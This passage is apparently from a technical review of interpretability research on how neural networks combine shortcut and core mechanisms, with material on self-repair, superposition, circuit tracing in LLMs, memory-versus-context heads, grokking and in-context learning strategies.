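The concept bottleneck, a baseline that classifies each biography only by how closely its representation matches a set of named concepts, did worse than removing hand-picked features. Removing those features also worked better on the worst group than removing features chosen with balanced labels, although the label-based method used information about both gender and profession. That method ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy, so it may have removed some that also helped identify the profession.

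Marks and colleagues present the method as a way to remove a shortcut nobody knew about in advance. In this experiment, though, they had designed the dataset and knew gender was the shortcut when they judged the features. Someone without that knowledge might find the features harder to judge, especially if the shortcut were less obviously irrelevant than gender.

### When other parts compensate

Eshuijs and colleagues point out that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, an effect known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts about facts, such as which sport a named player plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the original answer.

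In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more than it had before the ablation. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push the leading answer's logit down, pushed it down less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, might have led the network to compensate for such losses, but this model was trained without it.

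In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single heads in several families of models. They define it as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. In some cases the later parts of the model overcorrected, and the logit rose.

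Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone. The model divides its final activations by a scale, and removing a head usually reduces that scale from S to S′, so the other contributions grow by a factor of S/S′. For example, if a logit of 10 includes 0.5 from the head and S/S′ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

In a classifier with two labels, repair that multiplies both logits by the same factor has little effect on accuracy, because it changes the size of the margin but almost never its sign. Repair by later heads and feed-forward layers is more serious because it can make the shortcut effective again.

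Later layers had limited room to compensate for the disabled heads in the film-review experiment. Only one feed-forward layer follows head 11.2, although the heads in layer 10 have all of layer 11 after them. The same version of GPT-2 does have backup heads for supplying a name. Gong and colleagues confirmed their role by freezing them after removing the main heads, which sharply reduced the margin. Comparing each remaining head's logit difference before and after disabling the label heads would show whether anything similar happens with actors' names. It would also test whether accuracy on the original names stayed stable because other heads made up for damage to the core mechanism.

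A network may compensate for a removed unit without dormant backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some later units already oppose an earlier unit in the intact model. Removing the earlier unit also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. The late feed-forward layers that McGrath and colleagues describe fit this account.

This kind of opposition is common in more recent language models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for exact opposites. The similarity averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, so each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. Each layer also adjusted the strength of this correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. GPT-2 did not show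 the effect. Disabling a shortcut's heads may therefore have less predictable results in newer models than it did for Eshuijs and colleagues.

### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

Switching off a shortcut also requires parts of the network that correspond to it. Marks and colleagues had planned to repeat their experiment with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons, so that a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts.

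*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputes this account. Its author, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate half-neurons. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of half-neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Some that appear to mix jobs developed by extending an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on which weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

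Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" to the output in two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

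These findings would make it easier for a person to judge what a neuron does, but a neuron with one clear output can still serve several purposes. Disabling the "John" neuron would affect both topics. Similarly, a neuron that adds feminine words might support the gender shortcut in one text and the correct pronoun in another.

A shortcut may also involve too many neurons to inspect by hand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that a model needs only a small share of them for any given word. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this in 23 open models by removing the weakest neurons until the loss rose by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found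 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

The new results don't directly contradict Marks and colleagues, who use "neuron" more broadly. Their neurons include single coordinates of the running total that every layer adds to, whereas the recent work is about the hidden units of feed-forward layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition probably occurs in the running total but not in those hidden units. If so, both sides could be right about the neurons they studied.

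The gender experiment also put neurons at a disadvantage by removing only 55 of them, to match the 55 features. In a separate test on verb agreement, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The 55 neurons were therefore probably a small part of the gender mechanism. A fairer test would use only feed-forward neurons, select them by what they add to the output, and remove as many as it takes to switch off the shortcut.

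## Do large language models reach one answer by several routes?

Experimenters planted the names in the film reviews, so they knew which shortcut to look for. A general language model has no planted cue, but its training covers so much text that it may reach the same answer in several ways. For example, it may associate two words that often occur together and also work out the answer from separate facts. Two such routes are a shortcut and a core mechanism if some change to the input would make one favour a wrong answer while the other stays right.

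### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, uses two routes to complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One route has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The other goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", presumably because the two names often appear in the same texts.

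To trace the steps, they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, has 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features affect each other on this one prompt. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s · w_st,

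where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the strength of the connection. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. This sum is exact only because the method holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for the prompt. Finally, the researchers grouped features with related meanings by hand, for example all those for Texas.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing the same groups of features in the original model. They inhibited a group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values.

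| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken, and "Texas" features hardly change |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last row is the best evidence that the intermediate step matters, because the prompt still mentions Dallas. It is weak evidence about the strength of the direct route, since a large enough change to the state features could override that route. A better measure would be how strongly the model still favors Austin over other capitals when the Texas features are turned off and no other state's features replace them.

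If the question asked for the capital of the country containing Dallas, the two-step route should lead to Washington, but the direct route would fail because the association between the two cities would still favour Austin. The direct association is a shortcut here, and the two-step route is the core mechanism. Replacing Dallas with a small Texan town that texts rarely mention alongside Austin would also distinguish the two routes. The direct association would be weak, but the two-step route would succeed if the model knew which state the town was in. Such questions are a useful control because association alone cannot easily explain a right answer.

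The same two routes exist in at least one much weaker model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In a joint replication by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced a similar prompt and found Texas features that led to "say Austin" features, and other paths that ran straight from Dallas to Austin.

Parallel paths can also supply different parts of one answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines an 18-layer model that completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general. The other starts from the name and favours basketball. Inhibiting either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path. Changing the name to a tennis player's should redirect the second path and leave the first alone. Neither path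 is a shortcut for the other, because the model needs the first to narrow the answer to sports and the second to select the right sport.

### Rough size and last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses complementary paths to add numbers. For the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that determines its last digit exactly. On the first path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for "sum near 92". On the second, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for "sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. A third path of medium precision also contributes.

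The features for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in a memorised addition table. A network of this type needs them because it can't detect a sum in one step. Suppose a feature receives an input g(x) from the first number and h(y) from the second, and is active when their total is above zero. For any choice of g and h,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

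A feature that detects sums of 5 must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, which means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model avoids this by first recognising particular pairs and then combining them.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of one feature group's activations at a time. Reversing the feature for the 6 in 36 shut down the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. That match may be a coincidence, because reversing the feature for the 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2. Reversing the rough-size features shut down the size path but preserved the last digit. When the researchers reversed the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features, the model spread its answers over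 a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if it were using only a size estimate.

One could disable one path without affecting the other by hiding some of the digits. "3_ + 5_" leaves enough information to estimate the size of the sum but not to find its last digit, and "_6 + _9" does the reverse. Either path alone gives an incomplete answer but doesn't favour a competing one, whereas a forest background favours the wrong answer for a picture of a pelican. The two paths are therefore not a shortcut and a core mechanism.

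The model also uses the last-digit path outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Replacing it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

The prompt "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" comes closer to a conflict between routes. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but later features also need that 9 to compute 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, make the model favour 27. If "* 3" were removed from the prompt, 9 would be correct. Disabling the features for 4 + 5 should weaken both answers, much as disabling BERT's word-matching heads worsened its grammatical judgements.

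The model's explanations don't reveal any of this. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### Many heuristics and no general algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a general method of arithmetic in four models (Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B). They found that the models combine many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

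Activation patching first identified the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the result, which a linear probe could read accurately only from layer 16 onwards.

To measure how much of the model's arithmetic these parts explain, they replaced the output of every other part with its average and calculated

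F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)).

NL(c) is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit when only the parts in c work normally. M is the full model, and ∅ means that every part is set to its average. F averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. F can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong, because the right answer's logit may be only slightly below the highest one, so 0.96 does not mean 96% accuracy. The test also used only problems that the full model had solved.

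Within the important layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score. Many respond to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, 226 − 68 activates a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Together with a second neuron that favoured results ending in 8, it would give the most support to 158, 168 and 178. With enough such rules, the right answer gets more support than any other number. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it.

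An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one heuristic. The matching was fairly loose. A neuron matched a heuristic if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic covers, so it could still respond to many other problems.

The heuristics appeared early in training and gradually approached their final form. Even early on, they explained most of the model's arithmetic, so there is no sign that they replaced or joined an earlier mechanism.

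Calling these heuristics shortcuts would be misleading, because there is no known core mechanism beside them and each is correct where it applies. Changing the problem to 226 − 38 gives 188, which is outside the first neuron's range but still ends in 8. Each such change means that some heuristics no longer apply, while others still do. The model should fail when too few apply to single out one number.

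Some heuristics do mislead. In the joint replication, researchers at Goodfire traced GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the missing number should be greater than 11. Some features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and these favoured larger numbers. Others favoured large numbers whatever the first year was. That helps with 1711, but if the war began in 1790, those features could support an end date before the war started. These features are therefore a shortcut in the strict sense, and they operate beside features that take the first year into account. Another feature favoured even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use here.

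A general algorithm may exist even if these methods don't find it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Transcoders tend to break such a shape into separate features, so the addition table that Ameisen and colleagues found may be partly a product of the method. Nikankin and colleagues studied the model's own neurons, which avoids this problem. Still, an operation spread over many neurons might look like a set of unrelated heuristics to someone who examines each neuron separately.

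### How much the tracing leaves out

Tracing with a substitute model leaves much of the computation unexplained. The largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. They left out words that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

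To study a single prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the substitute's output match the original's exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the terms often make up so much of a graph that researchers can't trace the important paths. Even when the outputs match, the substitute may work differently from the original. Simplifying the graph with the usual settings removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

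The graph also can't explain the model's attention patterns. It shows what information moves from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attends to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so those tests can't reveal a route that works by redirecting attention.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose their published examples from these successes. The Dallas prompt therefore shows that a direct association and a two-step computation can coexist, but we can't use it to estimate how common this is.

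### A remembered fact against a stated one

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, it is easier to tell which route produced the answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as that Poland's capital is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. The model can recall "Warsaw" from training or copy "London" from the prompt. Pairing 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals gave about 63,000 prompts.

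Models recalled the true capital more often when the country was more common in the training text. They were also less likely to copy a common city such as Beijing than a rare one such as Palikir. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory.

The two routes need different inputs. A model can copy the capital of an invented country, which it cannot recall, if the prompt states it, and can recall a real country's capital when the prompt leaves it out. Neither route is inherently a shortcut, because the right answer depends on what the user wants. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football. Argentina's men were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then should use the new result if the prompt mentions it, but should not use a false statement that an attacker has inserted.

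### Changing the answer with a few heads

Yu and colleagues calculated how much each attention head directly contributed to the difference between two logits, the remembered city's minus the stated city's. From the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they picked a "memory head" that consistently favoured the remembered city and an "in-context head" that consistently favoured the stated one. They multiplied a head's value vectors, which carry the information it passes on, by a number α. A head that had contributed d to the difference then contributed αd.

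The best setting for the memory head was α = −0.7. It raised the share of answers that repeated the stated city from 26% to 86% and cut the share that gave the remembered one from 43% to 4%. This intervention is stronger than disabling the head, which would change the difference by −d. It changes the difference by −1.7d because the head's output now counts against the remembered city. The result shows that one head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the head contributes in normal use. Since only 43% of the original answers gave the remembered city, at least 17 points of the 60-point gain must come from prompts on which the model had named neither city.

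Strengthening memory was harder, and amplifying the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads may not be enough, because feed-forward layers also store facts. The memory head also favoured geographical words in general. When they applied the same change to questions about other subjects, both the remembered and the stated answers became less common. The head is therefore part of how the model recalls places, not a general switch between memory and context.

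Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts and found that a model can arrive at the remembered answer by suppressing the copied word. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 favoured the stated answer, "Google", on 96% of such prompts. Two attention heads in late layers accounted for about 70% of the suppression of the stated answer. They attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit by about 1.1 each, rather than retrieving "Apple" and promoting it. When Ortu and colleagues disabled both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%.

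They then multiplied the two heads' attention to the stated answer by 5. If each head's entire effect comes from that word, this lowers the stated answer's logit by about another 4 × (1.13 + 1.05) ≈ 8.7, before any response from later parts of the model. The table compares the results with those for larger models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia and added the newer Llama 3.1.

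| Model | Change | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two heads' attention to the stated answer × 5 | 4% → 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Three heads' attention to the stated answer × 5 | 30% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Main copying head disabled, or two factual heads × 5 | 15% → 22% |

A further test by Dotsinski and colleagues supports the idea that these heads suppress copying and do little for recall. They reworded the prompts as questions, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and applied the same change to GPT-2. The number of stated answers fell by 1,996, but the number of factual answers rose by only 593. The model now gave some other word on about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts.

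The factual answers may not all come from memory either. Over half of the original prompts are about vehicles or electronics, and nearly all of these ask which company makes a product. The product's name often includes the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". GPT-2 could therefore take a shortcut and copy the true answer from the name instead of recalling it. Asking about the iPhone would rule out this shortcut but not recall, because the name doesn't include "Apple". After the change to the two heads, factual answers outnumbered stated ones only in vehicles, electronics, and internet and telecoms.

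A prompt's wording can affect the answer as much as the attention heads do. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question raised GPT-2's share of factual answers from 5% to 50% without changing the network. Repeating the sentence evidently makes the model more likely to copy.

### Do the same heads work in larger models?

In Llama 3.1, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one attention head that strongly favoured the stated answer, and the heads that favoured the fact were less specialised than in the older models. Either the computation is spread over more parts of the model, or their method misses the important parts. They measured each head by converting its output directly into logits, which may be less reliable in larger models.

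*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes a clearer division between memory heads and context heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. It ranks the heads by their importance for each answer, takes the top 5% as memory heads and context heads, and locates the conflict where their outputs combine. But Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Fouilhé and colleagues, later found that memory heads and context heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of changing several heads aren't always additive. If so, disabling a "memory head" would not reliably remove the memory route.

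Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' tests of behaviour, but not their changes to attention heads, on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They added five other kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays and who wrote a book. Larger models again relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers. This is partly because small models remember fewer facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models recalled none of the books' authors even without a conflicting statement, so they weren't choosing between two working routes when they gave the stated author. The effect of a country's frequency disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had seen even rare countries often enough.

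The balance between the routes also depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of stated answers from 29% to 93%, but the same text lowered it by up to 39 points in some other models. The strength of each route seems to vary with the prompt, whereas each mechanism in the additive model of birds and backgrounds has a fixed strength. A measurement made with one wording may therefore not hold for another.

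## When does the shortcut mechanism disappear?

In most of the networks described so far, the shortcut kept some influence after the core feature had developed. The clearest cases of one mechanism replacing another come from small networks that memorise their training examples and only later learn the rule behind them. Researchers can follow both mechanisms through training in these networks, although memorising is not the same as using a shortcut.

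### From memorised sums to addition

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small arithmetic tasks. Long after a network had fitted its training examples perfectly, its accuracy on new examples could rise from chance to 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what changes inside such a network. Its one-layer transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

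The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For the inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c with a sum of waves,

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes five values, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. If the waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

Memorised answers have no such pattern, so they are spread thinly over all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure the two solutions separately, by writing the network's logits as a sum of waves and calculating two losses. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs, which shows how well memorisation works alone. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies, which shows how well the addition rule works alone.

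| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High | Falls |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Level | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Falls sharply |

During circuit formation, the network comes to rely on the rule for its training pairs, but it still answers unseen pairs wrongly, probably because the memorising components produce wrong answers that outweigh the rule. Clean-up then removes them, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, because the rule fits the data with smaller weights. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation.

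Even here, the replacement may not be quite complete. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the finished network cut its loss by 70%, so something was still interfering slightly. But the loss was already close to zero, and the interference didn't affect accuracy. Barez and colleagues point out in their review that researchers usually derive measures like this one from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so they can't use them to discover an unknown mechanism while it forms.

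### A few neurons take over

The change is also visible in individual neurons. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the parity of three bits in a string of 40, using only 1,000 training examples, few enough to memorise. At several points in training, they removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and stopped when removing more would change the network's predictions.

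Before the network generalised, its predictions depended on a large share of its neurons. Afterwards, six or eight neurons were enough to produce its predictions in each of five runs. Those neurons had average-sized weights until shortly before the change, when their weights grew rapidly. The weights of the neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then shrank to near zero.

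Merrill and colleagues add that the early mechanism does more than memorise. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer got some unseen sums right before it generalised fully. Its accuracy matched the share of unseen pairs whose reverse was in the training data. It had apparently learned the partial rule that 5 + 3 has the same answer as 3 + 5.

### Why the cheaper solution wins

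*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Once two mechanisms both fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other can reduce the weight-decay penalty without changing the logits. On this account, a network groks if the general rule is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn.

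A network needs larger weights to memorise each additional example, but a rule that already gives the right answer needs no change. Memorisation should therefore be the more efficient solution only below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested the premise about weights on networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, and on networks that used only the rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while the networks using the rule did not.

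This led to the prediction that the change can reverse. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition and continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The examples in the subset still fit the rule, but fitting them with the rule now took larger weights than memorizing them. Accuracy collapsed at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.

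Near the critical size, both mechanisms can contribute to a network's output. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended training with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, 83% in one example. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The critical size depends on the starting weights as well as the task. An accuracy of about 70% required around 2,000 pairs when training started from random weights but only 800 to 1,000 when it started from a network that had already learned the rule.

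Whether the less efficient mechanism disappears or only shrinks depends on how the penalty grows with a mechanism's strength. Varma and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which multiplying all of a mechanism's weights by s multiplies its output by s^κ. In a simple network without bias terms, κ is the number of layers. Let P be the size of the weights a mechanism needs for one unit of output. If all the mechanisms give identical logits on the training data, the solution with the lowest loss has two forms:

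- For κ of 2 or more, the most efficient mechanism gets all the strength and the others get none.
- For κ below 2, every mechanism keeps a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

A mechanism that needs weights twice as large as another's is an eighth as strong as the other when κ = 1.2, and a 64th as strong when κ = 1.5. The theorem describes the best solution, which training may not reach.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is also incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker tendency towards efficient solutions. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), which also studies modular addition, likewise treats weight decay as the main cause but calls the precise dynamics unclear. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to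 384 training set-ups. According to the formula, doubling the weight decay shortens the wait for generalisation by about a third, and doubling the data shortens it by about three quarters. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation.

### How far memorisation resembles a shortcut

Memorisation and shortcuts are both quick to learn, reduce the training loss and fail on some new data. But a shortcut is right on most new examples from the same distribution as the training data, even though it gets some training examples wrong. Memorisation gets every training example right and is almost useless on new ones.

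The more important difference for replacement is that memorisation needs more capacity as the data grow, whereas a background detector handles a million pictures with the same weights as a thousand. Shortcuts also tend to be simple. Merrill and colleagues describe a standard way to compute the parity of k bits with 2^k neurons, which would take 16 neurons for the four-bit shortcut that Qiu and colleagues used and 1,024 for their ten-bit core feature. Smaller constructions exist, and Qiu and colleagues' network had only 100 hidden neurons, but the shortcut presumably still needs much less capacity than the core feature. The pressure that removes memorised answers may therefore leave a shortcut in place.

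We can make this more precise by adding a cost to the additive model of the two mechanisms, a step that Varma and colleagues don't take. Suppose κ = 2, so that the penalty on a mechanism is proportional to its strength. Each unit of core evidence costs c_c and each unit of shortcut evidence costs c_s. Without a shortcut, the core mechanism grows until the benefit of strengthening it further, 1/(1 + e^(γ_c)) per unit, equals c_c. Introducing a small amount of shortcut would have a benefit of (2λ − 1)/(1 + e^(γ_c)) per unit, since it helps on majority examples and hurts on minority ones. The best solution therefore has no shortcut if

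c_s ≥ (2λ − 1)c_c.

At an agreement rate of 0.9, the shortcut disappears only if its weight-decay penalty is at least 80% of the core mechanism's. At 0.6, the threshold is 20%. At 1, only the mechanism with the smaller penalty remains, as in Varma and colleagues' theorem. The strength of the weight decay does not affect these thresholds, provided it is weak enough for the core mechanism to develop.

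This would explain why regularisation failed to remove the parity shortcut at high agreement rates. It would also explain why the shortcut faded at an agreement rate of 0.6, but only if the shortcut's regularisation penalty was more than a fifth of the core feature's, which nobody has measured.

### A strategy displaced by one that shares its parts

In grokking, the mechanism that generalises prevails, but Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, describe a case where the more general strategy does not. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters followed by a third for it to label. The third character always matches one of the first two, though the drawing may differ, and each character keeps the same label throughout training.

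The network can find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label. This is in-context learning, and it also works for labels the network has never seen paired with that character. The network can also remember which label belongs to the character and copy that label from wherever it appears in the prompt. Both strategies give the same answer on every training sequence, so Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to tell them apart. As training went on, the network first gave the matching character's label from the prompt, then gave mixed answers, and finally gave the remembered label every time.

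The two strategies share the second layer, whose heads find the right label and copy it. For in-context learning, heads in the first layer pass information about each character to the label after it, and the second-layer heads use this to find the label. In the later strategy, each position in the first-layer heads attends to itself instead of the previous position. Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, which hardly changed the behaviour of versions from after the initial stage of training. Keeping the first layer fixed stopped the shift from one strategy to the other.

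Sharing parts also helped the losing strategy, in-context learning, develop. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer of a network that had ended up using memory. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

They represent it with a simple model,

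L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which depends on the components a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the later strategy, which depends on d, b and c. The shared components b and c represent the second layer, while a and d represent the two uses of the first layer. The last term penalises the network for having both a and d. If μ is above zero, in-context learning develops quickly but can't bring the loss to zero alone, so the slower strategy replaces it. If μ is zero, whichever strategy develops first can stay.

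If the model is right, making in-context learning as accurate as the competing mechanism should preserve it. In the original data, the matching characters were usually different drawings, which made them harder to match. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer.

### Replacement in both directions

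Researchers have since proposed two accounts to predict which strategy a network will end up using. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences from a limited number of sources. In one task, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns. The network can memorise the urns and identify which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the urn's proportions from the drawn balls alone, which also works for new urns.

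Wurgaft and colleagues model the output as a weighted average of these two strategies. The memorising strategy has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = aN^b ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is the advantage of memorising in training loss, and ΔK reflects how much more complex memorising is than the general strategy. The constants a and b are positive, with b below 1. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network uses the general strategy. As N grows, the advantage in loss eventually outweighs the complexity term, and the network shifts to memorising. If b were 0.5, halving ΔL would mean four times as much training before this shift. Across three tasks, the predicted weights of the two strategies had correlations of at least 0.98 with measurements of the networks' behaviour.

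In the urn task, complexity only delays memorisation, whereas in grokking, weight decay keeps penalising inefficient mechanisms throughout training. Both solutions fit the training examples in grokking, so weight decay favours the more efficient one, but in the urn task memorising gives a lower loss, so it dominates with enough training. However, the urn-task account is fitted only to the networks' outputs, so the parts of a network that implement the general strategy could remain after the strategy stops influencing those outputs.

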